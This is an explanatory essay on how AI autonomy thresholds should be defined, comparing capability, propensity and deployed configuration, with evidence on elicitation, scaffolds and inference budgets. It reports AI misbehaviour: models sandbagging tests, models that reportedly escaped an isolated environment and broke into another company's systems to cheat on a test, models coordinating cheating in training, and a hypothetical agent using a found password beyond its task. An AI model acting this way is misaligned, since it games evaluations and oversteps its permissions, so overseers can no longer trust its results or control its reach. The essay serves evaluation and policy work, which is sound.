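# What an AI Autonomy Threshold Should Measure: Capability, Propensity or Deployed Configuration

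## Three things an autonomy threshold could measure

An autonomy threshold is a stated level of independent action by an AI at which a duty, restriction or ban begins. An AI acts independently to the extent that it carries out a task over many steps, choosing each one itself, without anyone approving or directing it. A developer may sell a system below the threshold more or less like other software, but above it the developer has to guard the model against theft, require a person's approval for certain actions, report to an authority, or keep the system off the market.

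Many thresholds come from AI companies' safety frameworks. A framework names abilities that would be too dangerous without added protection and commits the company to certain steps once a model has them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that some frameworks list safeguards or security measures the company must have in place once a model crosses a threshold. Others require the company to add its protections and then assess again whether the remaining risk allows release.

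Lawmakers also set thresholds, often using the amount of training computation as a proxy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes of the EU's AI Act. But the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also directs providers to consider what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow it to do.

Some people would go further and limit AI to tools, meaning systems that answer questions or do a bounded job and leave every consequential action to a person. They would ban any system above the threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a roughly similar design. Its predictor has no stake in the consequences of its answers, and ordinary code around the predictor withholds an answer when the predicted extra risk of harm exceeds a set level. A legal limit would still need to define which systems count as tools.

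An autonomy threshold could measure at least three things: what a model can do when a skilled team works hard to draw out its abilities, what it tends to do unasked, and what the product around it lets it do. The choice of measure already matters in practice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives an example from cybersecurity, where OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on the expected harm, so the same model can cross one and not the other.

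### Models, scaffolds and time horizons

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can't open a file or send an email.

A scaffold (also called a harness) is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep notes. It passes the model's output to a tool, such as a program that runs code, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the task is done or the allowance runs out. An AI agent is a model that uses a scaffold to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight, and an agent run is one attempt at one task.

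That allowance is the inference budget, the amount of computation a model is allowed to use on one task, usually counted in tokens (short pieces of text). With a bigger budget, the model can reason for longer, or try several approaches and keep the best, so the same weights can give better results. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this improvement inference gain. They distinguish it from systems gain, which comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow extra training, and from asset gain, which comes from things the original developer or tester doesn't have, such as classified data. None of the three requires a new base model.

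Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the methods that the EU's code gives as examples, including more computation at test time, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of example) and more careful prompts. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test showed and the ability someone could bring out.

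Safeguards have the opposite effect. They are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop a capable model from causing harm. Most of them don't reduce the model's ability, but make it harder to use.

The last term is the time horizon, the usual yardstick for how much an agent can do. It is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, arrives at the figure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, and it relies on expert estimates or trial completions for some of the rest. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If h is the time horizon, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

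1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half.

The hours in a time horizon describe how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A legal threshold set in hours of time horizon therefore uses difficulty on one kind of work as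 a stand-in for autonomy in general, which may be reasonable.

### Capability, propensity and deployed configuration

Capability is the best performance a model can reach under any setup in a stated set of setups. The set has to be stated because somebody can always write a better scaffold or spend more on computation, so a model has no single best performance. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues similarly defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" A capability threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an actor, a budget and a deadline.

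Propensity is how often a model does something in given circumstances when nobody has told it to. It is a rate, so it means little without a count of opportunities and a description of the circumstances. A model that deletes a folder on a user's order has shown that it can, whereas deleting the folder when asked to tidy a spreadsheet is evidence about its propensity. A model can also have an ability without the propensity to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

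Deployed configuration is the model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions, budget, safeguards and users in actual use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction among risk factors. It classes capabilities and propensities as intrinsic to the AI system and lists three extrinsic factors: deployment context (the use and the environment), affordances (the system's available resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and permissions (its authorisations to use them). For example, an email account connected to an agent is an affordance, and authorisation to send messages from it without a person's approval is a permission.

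Each of the three can be high while the others are low.

- High capability alone: a company puts a very strong model behind a translation page. In the hands of a skilled team with a good scaffold, the model could finish a week-long software project. It almost never does anything unasked, and on the page it can only turn French into English.
- High propensity alone: a small, weak model attempts to send an email nobody asked for in one test run out of five. It loses track of any task after a few minutes, and the product it runs in has no email tool, so the attempts go nowhere.
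- A powerful deployed configuration alone: a business connects a simple, obedient model to its payment system and lets it approve invoices with no human check, thousands of times a day. The model can do only short tasks and does them as instructed. Its mistakes still move real money before anyone looks.

This independence has a limit. If testers try the deployed setup, a model can't perform better in use than its measured capability, because capability is the best result across all the setups tried. The invoice case adds authority, which no test of skill captures. A deployed model can also exceed its measured capability when an operator has tools or data that the testers' setups lacked. Goemans and colleagues call this asset gain.

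### One model, different verdicts

Suppose a rule sets its autonomy threshold at a time horizon of 16 hours, about two working days for a skilled person, and a company submits a model, M, for approval. With a scaffold that anyone can download, M reaches a time horizon of 5 hours. After a specialist team tunes the scaffold, tools and inference budget, M reaches 20 hours. When M works as an agent, it takes an unauthorised step in 1 of every 2,000 runs, such as using a password it found in a file to enter a system outside its task. The company sells M only inside a product that can read documents and do nothing else.

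| Object of the threshold | Finding for M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, public scaffold only | 5 hours | Below the line |
| Capability, specialist tuning included | 20 hours | Above the line |
| Propensity | Unauthorised step in 1 of 2,000 agent runs | Depends on the rate the rule tolerates |
| Deployed configuration | Reads documents, takes no other action | Below the line |

Measuring capability produces two different results for M, and neither test contains an error. A rule that counts only public scaffolds clears M, while a rule that also counts what a specialist team can build does not. The elicitation gap is 15 hours, a factor of four, for the same model.

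Propensity is a rate, so the 16-hour line, which is set in hours of task length, is a poor fit for it. The rule would need a second number, a limit on how often a model takes unauthorised steps. M, at 1 in 2,000 runs, would pass a limit of 1 in 1,000 but fail a limit of 1 in 10,000. How reassuring M's rate is also depends on volume. Customers who start 100,000 runs a month would see about 50 such steps, while a tester who makes only 2,000 runs has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none.

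If the threshold measures deployed configuration, M is far below it. The product has no tool for running code or changing files, so it could hardly begin most of the tasks used to measure a time horizon, and it couldn't use the password in the file. That result looks right to most people if the threshold is meant to limit what this product does to its customers. It is much less reassuring to someone worried about theft of the weights, since a thief would get the model without the product's limits.

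Real estimates are less precise than M's figures. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which covers both of M's results. That interval reflects how much the estimate would change with a different sample of tasks, while the gap between M's results comes from work that specialists did. A certifier would have to deal with both, and the interval around M's 5-hour result alone might extend past 16 hours.

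The position of the line is also awkward. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. In this example, M's 5 and 20 hours are exact.

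The rule-writer must choose which of these three things to measure, or decide which duty should depend on which. If the choice is capability, a certifier who has seen only the 5-hour result must also decide how large an elicitation margin to add, to allow for better results from specialists who haven't tried yet. Tripling the result gives 15 hours and wrongly clears M, because the multiplier must be at least 3.2 for M to reach the 16-hour threshold.

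M's circumstances will also change. The company may add a code-running tool to its document reader, someone else may publish a scaffold as good as the specialists', or the company may release the weights, after which anyone with enough skill and computing power can assemble the 20-hour version. M's weights could stay the same through each of these events, so the rule also has to settle whether an approval based on the 5-hour test, or on the read-only product, still holds.

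## Capability: what a model could do if someone tried hard

The model M had two capability results because two rules counted different setups. A setup is everything a tester can vary around the weights, such as the prompt, scaffold, tools, inference budget, number of attempts and any extra training. Let S be the set of setups that a rule counts, and let p(s) be the model's success rate on a fixed collection of tasks in setup s. Then

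capability over S = the largest value of p(s) for any s in S.

Adding setups to S can raise this number but never lower it, and which setups belong in S depends on who is eliciting the capability. A student with a free weekend can try fewer setups than the developer's engineers, who can retrain the model and spend far more on computation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), any claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

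*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug, on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Researchers on Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt per bug and 100% with several. The model's capability on these tasks is therefore 5%, 71% or 100%, depending on whether S includes the new scaffold and repeated attempts. The effect isn't limited to this old model. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some agent tasks.

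The definition refers to a success rate because even a program that prints random words will occasionally print a right answer. S has to exclude setups that do the work themselves, since a scaffold that already contained the finished answer would make any model look capable. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) offers a helpful philosophical account, in which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

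*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring risk by how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given what that actor already has. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges, but that kind of technical help might matter a good deal to a state with a civilian nuclear programme.

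### Why a test gives a floor when a threshold needs a ceiling

Testers can try only some of the setups in S, so the best result they find is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the true maximum. A result above the threshold shows that the model has crossed it, but a result below doesn't show that it hasn't, because an untried setup might do better. To clear a model, a regulator needs an upper bound, meaning some assurance that no setup in S would put the model over the threshold.

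Even a measured lower bound on a model's capability can be too high. If a team tries fifty setups on the same few tasks and reports the best one, that setup's score partly reflects luck, so the team should rerun it on fresh tasks.

Statistics can quantify uncertainty about a single setup. Suppose a rule tolerates a success rate below 1%. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% will fail n independent trials in a row with probability 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at 299 trials. So 299 straight failures are decent evidence that the rate in that setup is under 1%. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 straight failures. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat claims that a model lacks a capability as tests of this kind. They also derive a procedure that checks results as they come in and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average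 when the capability is absent. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean test result should change a reader's beliefs. If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful output, a reader who initially thought harmful-output rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to about 44%. Tests of ordinary size therefore give very little evidence about rare failures, though they are informative about common ones.

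More trials in one setup don't show what would happen in setups nobody tried. Kaur finds that a clean result carries almost no evidence about whether any elicitation at all could bring out a dangerous output, however many prompts the tester used. The tester's skill matters more than the number of prompts. If a team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign by that team divides the odds of danger by nine. That is as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts give in the 1-in-1,000 case, but relying on it requires grounds for believing the 90% figure.

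Occasionally, evaluators can rule out a capability without testing for it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early text model, which can't process audio because of how its developers built and trained it. It's hard to see how a similar argument could show that a model can't finish a week-long software project.

### The case for capability

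The argument for putting an autonomy threshold on capability has three premises:

- Setups are easy to change and people can steal weights, so the way a company currently packages a model may not last.
- A model that can't do something in any setup people can reach can't cause harm by doing it.
- Testers can measure ability before release, while the company can still hold the model back.

If these premises are true, the threshold should measure capability. A similar argument appears in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument for use in safety cases, that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

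An inability argument is appealing largely because it needs few other assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". It contrasts this with a control argument, in which the system could cause harm but restrictions prevent it. The control argument also has to assume that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system to unlock its abilities.

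The premise about changing setups is mostly right. Barnett and Thiergart report that experts thought determined states could already steal leading models' weights in 2024. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a safety case from Google DeepMind and lists the objections still open against its inability argument. One objection, which it rates as highly serious, is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add an ability to act covertly that the tested model lacked.

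But some people can change a model's setup more easily than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and withdraw it, and customers can't retrain it beyond what the company allows. Someone who holds the weights faces none of these limits. The premise therefore supports measuring capability over the setups that the relevant people could reach, not every setup imaginable. They can reach many more setups if the developer publishes the weights.

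The premise about inability is close to true by definition, but it covers only harm that requires the ability in question. The simple invoice model in the earlier example could do a lot of damage with very little skill. A rule-writer can also name the wrong ability. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises this problem. Anthropic had argued that risk was low because its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically without full automation, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

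Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how many steps lie between "can't cause this harm" and a test score. Their template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and narrows it in stages:

- Pick the easiest ways the model could contribute to harm, such as helping a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.
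- Choose proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string.
- Measure how well people at different skill levels do on these tasks. The danger point is where the model lifts the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
- Run the model in several setups and check that it stays below that point.

Each stage can fail. Attack methods may be secret, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on, and a state may have better private fine-tuning data than the evaluators. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that they considered every important threat, that the proxy tasks are valid and that elicitation was adequate.

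The premise about testing before release is the weakest, as the METR review illustrates. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning it scored too high for them to rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was a chance of under 50%. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually.

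METR judged this evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests. It also relied on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without a credible report of the model automating a risky field of research, evidence that is available only after release.

Release also comes late, because companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that during an internal test of cybersecurity capabilities, models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them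 cheat on the test.

So the premise should probably be that testers can measure a model's ability under strong containment before a company puts it to work internally. Outside testers can get access at that stage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### Bounding adversaries

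Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out a model's full capability. Taken literally, this would make capability thresholds unworkable. The usual reply is that a rule only needs a bound on what the people and models actually involved could do, not an absolute ceiling.

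*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a clear account of how to find an upper bound on a deployment's risk. The developer replaces each untrusted person or model in the deployment with a bounding adversary, a stand-in at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces, and estimates the risk from what the stand-ins achieve.

Suppose a developer worries that its coding agent might plant backdoors, hidden ways into the software it writes. The risk measure is the number of backdoors planted over the whole deployment. The developer builds realistic programming tasks with the planned monitoring in place. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, prompts the model to plant as many backdoors as it can without being detected. The instructed model stands in for one that might do this of its own accord. The developer then uses the results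 to cautiously estimate the number of backdoors in real use.

Redwood Research distinguishes two uses of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates what malicious people could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model might do if real use brought out behaviour that testing hadn't.

If the model and its surroundings stay fixed, evaluators can fairly easily bound what people could get the model to do by comparing labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably better at eliciting its capabilities. If hobbyists publish a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it as easily as the terrorists can.

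The method works less well against states. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may not match a state's expertise, and that information about what a state can do is often classified. The method also fails when the deployment keeps changing. For a model with published weights, a developer would need a stand-in for roughly the entire machine learning research community, which it can't hire. For a model on the developer's own servers, Redwood Research suggests treating the deployment as a series of fixed periods and testing again as methods improve, so that the developer can intervene if a new result looks dangerous.

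Evaluators often have an advantage over attackers because they can use a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. People favour capability thresholds partly because weights can be stolen, yet the best argument that a capability test was thorough enough may assume that they won't be. A certifier can avoid relying on that assumption only by using evaluators who would outperform the thieves on equal terms.

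Another way to deal with the missing upper bound on capability is to forecast it. *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* suggests predicting a range for the model's capability, including under future elicitation methods, and requiring the 95% upper bound to stay below the threshold. Like most safety regulation, this does not require proof. Whether to trust the forecast depends on how often evaluators have been surprised before, which also affects how large the elicitation margin should be.

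Neither reply works as well when the threat is the model itself. To assess misuse, evaluators only need to find the abilities that people can elicit, but a model pursuing its own ends might use abilities that no human evaluator thought to look for.

### Do companies test the strongest version?

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies weren't doing this. He focused on task-specific versions, which a developer trains to show how capable a model can become in one dangerous area. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing these versions, and that public reports gave limited evidence that it was doing so. A commenter who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that it would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning, and said that fine-tuning still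 wasn't the norm almost three years later.

Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because outsiders keep improving the scaffolding. Adler agreed that this is generally true, but said that companies sometimes have specialised versions in house and don't seem to test those either.

Given the definition of capability, a specialised version that already exists inside the company belongs in S, since staff can use it and a thief could take it. The elicitation margin covers versions that nobody has built yet. The case for building a dangerous version purely to test it is less clear, because the company then has to guard that version as well.

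Industry guidance is more modest than what Adler wanted. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping test models with reduced safety restrictions, "potentially including" further fine-tuning for the abilities of concern. It also recommends matching the effort to what realistic adversaries would invest, and either allowing for improvements in technique or setting an expiry date on the results. Practice seems to have improved at some companies since Adler wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, but finds that safety frameworks across the industry sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

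### Teams of agents, deliberate underperformance and a line everyone has crossed

A test of one agent may miss what many can do together. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that someone could pair a model that is good at ideas but bad at carrying them out with one that has the opposite strengths. CSIS reports that, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating, though nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations.

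A certifier can simply count teams of copies of one model as setups in S and apply the inference budget to the whole team. Combinations with other companies' models are harder. A certifier could test a new model alongside the best ones already available, but not alongside models that don't exist yet. An approval based on capability should therefore probably lapse when a strong complementary model appears, although this would inconvenience a developer who had no part in that model's release.

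The next difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Goemans and Buhl's 2024 template called this hypothetical and judged that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* was treating it as a current problem. It lists the objection that a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour as unresolved, and rates that objection as highly serious for the inability argument.

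The main response to a model that may be holding back is to train it on the dangerous task as well as prompting it. If holding back lowers its score in training, training should tend to remove the habit. Redwood Research thinks this will often work, but only if the training tasks resemble the test closely enough for the model to hold back on both, and if people or automatic scoring can recognise good performance. It could fail where the model is better than the people judging it or where, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, developers lack the examples to train on.

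Researchers can check the method by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then testing whether elicitation recovers the ability without the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews this work, along with attempts to detect underperformance from a model's written reasoning or internal activity. Detectors based on internal activity work unevenly across models and generalise poorly between types of deception. Recovering a password-locked ability is encouraging, but a model that had come to hold back for its own reasons might respond differently. Training is probably an adequate answer for a model well below its testers' level, but nobody has shown that it is for a model well above it.

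The last objection is that a threshold no longer distinguishes between leading models once all of them have crossed it. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article on the news site Transformer, described how companies had relied on "safety-through-incompetence", the reasoning that a model that scored badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a weapon. That reasoning no longer works once models saturate the tests, as Anthropic's models have.

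How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If crossing it requires a company to protect the weights and report to an authority, it is fine for every leading company to owe those duties, and the threshold still separates leading models from the many weaker ones. If crossing it triggers a ban, regulators must either remove every leading model from the market or relax the rule. Raising the threshold helps only if someone can build tests hard enough to show which models remain below it.

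A regulator also can't use a capability line to choose between two products whose models are both above it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* encounters the same limit. Its safety case relies mainly on control measures, and it argues there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument.

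## Fixing the scaffold, tools and inference budget

If a rule only requires a certifier to "measure capability", whoever configures the test decides the verdict on a model like M. The usual remedy is for the rule to fix a reference setup, meaning the scaffold, tools, inference budget and number of attempts used in testing.

### What a reference setup has to specify

The rule needs to settle at least eight things:

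- Scaffold. Popular coding scaffolds put out more than two releases a day, as Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, so the rule has to give a version as well as a name.
- Tools, including internet access. In early runs, Liu and Han let their coding agents use the web. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.
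- Refusals. A refused task scores the same as a failed one, so a capability test needs the refusals off.
- Fine-tuning. The rule should say whether testers may train the model further, on what data and for how long.
- Tokens per task. An agent resends its conversation at every step, so nearly all its input tokens are text the model has already received. The rule has to say whether those count. It should also fix how long a single reply can be and what the scaffold does when the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once.
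- Attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models answer the same question repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, this added 25 points when the test software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't.
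- Human hints. Detailed instructions can raise a score while leaving the agent less to decide. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) recommends reporting results on a ladder that runs from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. This matters a lot for an autonomy threshold, since a model that finishes a 20-hour task by following a person's detailed script hasn't shown much independence.
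- Elicitation effort, in staff time. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the rest. A score that took three weeks of tuning isn't comparable with one that took an afternoon.

### How much difference a scaffold makes

In February 2026, METR tested whether popular coding products would beat the plain scaffolds it normally uses. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. It then compared their time horizons with those it had already measured for the same models in its own scaffolds, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the best-rated one.

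METR then randomly resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR's explanation is that people mostly check on these products' agents as they work, while nobody answers an agent during a time-horizon task. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. METR also warned that its adapters for the two products were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better, though probably not by more than a factor of two. A gain of that size could matter near a threshold, since a model measured at 10 hours would cross a 16-hour line if a better-matched scaffold doubled its result.

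Other comparisons of coding scaffolds have found similar results. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper for the machine learning conference ICML, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and with only 50 tasks most of those differences could easily be chance. Token use differed much more. With one of the models, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more steps, so most of the gap probably came from how much text it sent at each step.

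The same token limit therefore affects scaffolds differently. A reference setup that allowed 200,000 tokens per task would probably have little effect on Goose but stop many OpenCode runs before they finished.

Liu and Han ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects. They also reran the same setup unchanged, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning with no change. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve scaffold comparisons.

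The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it doesn't ask a model to continue a reply that has hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Some studies have found much bigger effects. Starace tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault on the provider's side, and counting those as failures halves it. On the harder questions, Opus was the most sensitive to the scaffold of the three Anthropic models, although Starace had predicted that stronger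 models would depend on it less. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the task. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code, and in 11 of 12 on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

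A specialised scaffold isn't always the best one, however. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the leaderboard's team, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for that benchmark. When Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, it scored 78%, and 95% after the team corrected grading errors. The Claude Code run was also cheaper, at $87 against $169, according to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Opus 4.1, an earlier model, scored 42% in Claude Code and 51% with CORE-Agent.

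### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how capable the weaker scaffold was in each comparison. METR, Vats and Golev, and Liu and Han compared competent general-purpose scaffolds that all let the model run commands and respond to the results. Once a scaffold can do that, further engineering seems to add little on average. Large gaps tend to appear when one scaffold lacks something the task requires. In Starace's study, the ReAct baseline had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool and lacked a text editor. Both of the others clearly beat it with Opus on the harder questions, so some of the 28 points may be due to the tools.

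Google's work on finding software bugs fits this explanation. Its Big Sleep system, the successor to Project Naptime, gave a model a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first language model agent to find a previously unknown vulnerability.

The match between model and scaffold also matters. The leaderboard team suggested that the jump on CORE-Bench may have happened because Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hold back stronger ones. METR's results are some evidence for the second explanation. METR tested the same model, Opus 4.5, and found Claude Code no better than ReAct, a very plain scaffold. If tuning for Claude Code were the main cause, it should probably have beaten ReAct too. But METR used different tasks, so this isn't decisive.

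Some of the published differences may be noise. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. On CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks, the reversal for Opus 4.1 is a difference of four tasks, and a rerun might erase it. The jump for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is hard to explain by chance.

For a certifier, choosing between two good scaffolds is therefore a fairly small worry. The larger danger is that the scaffold the rule names suits a particular model badly. Starace observes that running even one alternative scaffold would show whether a score is fragile in this way. A sensible minimum might be to run the model twice in the developer's scaffold and twice in a plain general-purpose one.

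### How much difference the inference budget makes

Anyone with enough money can increase the inference budget, but building a better scaffold usually takes some skill. Most of the evidence on large budgets comes from AISI, and the strongest of it is about hacking.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a security company. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than was usual. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. Runs cost around $10 on average and at most $60.

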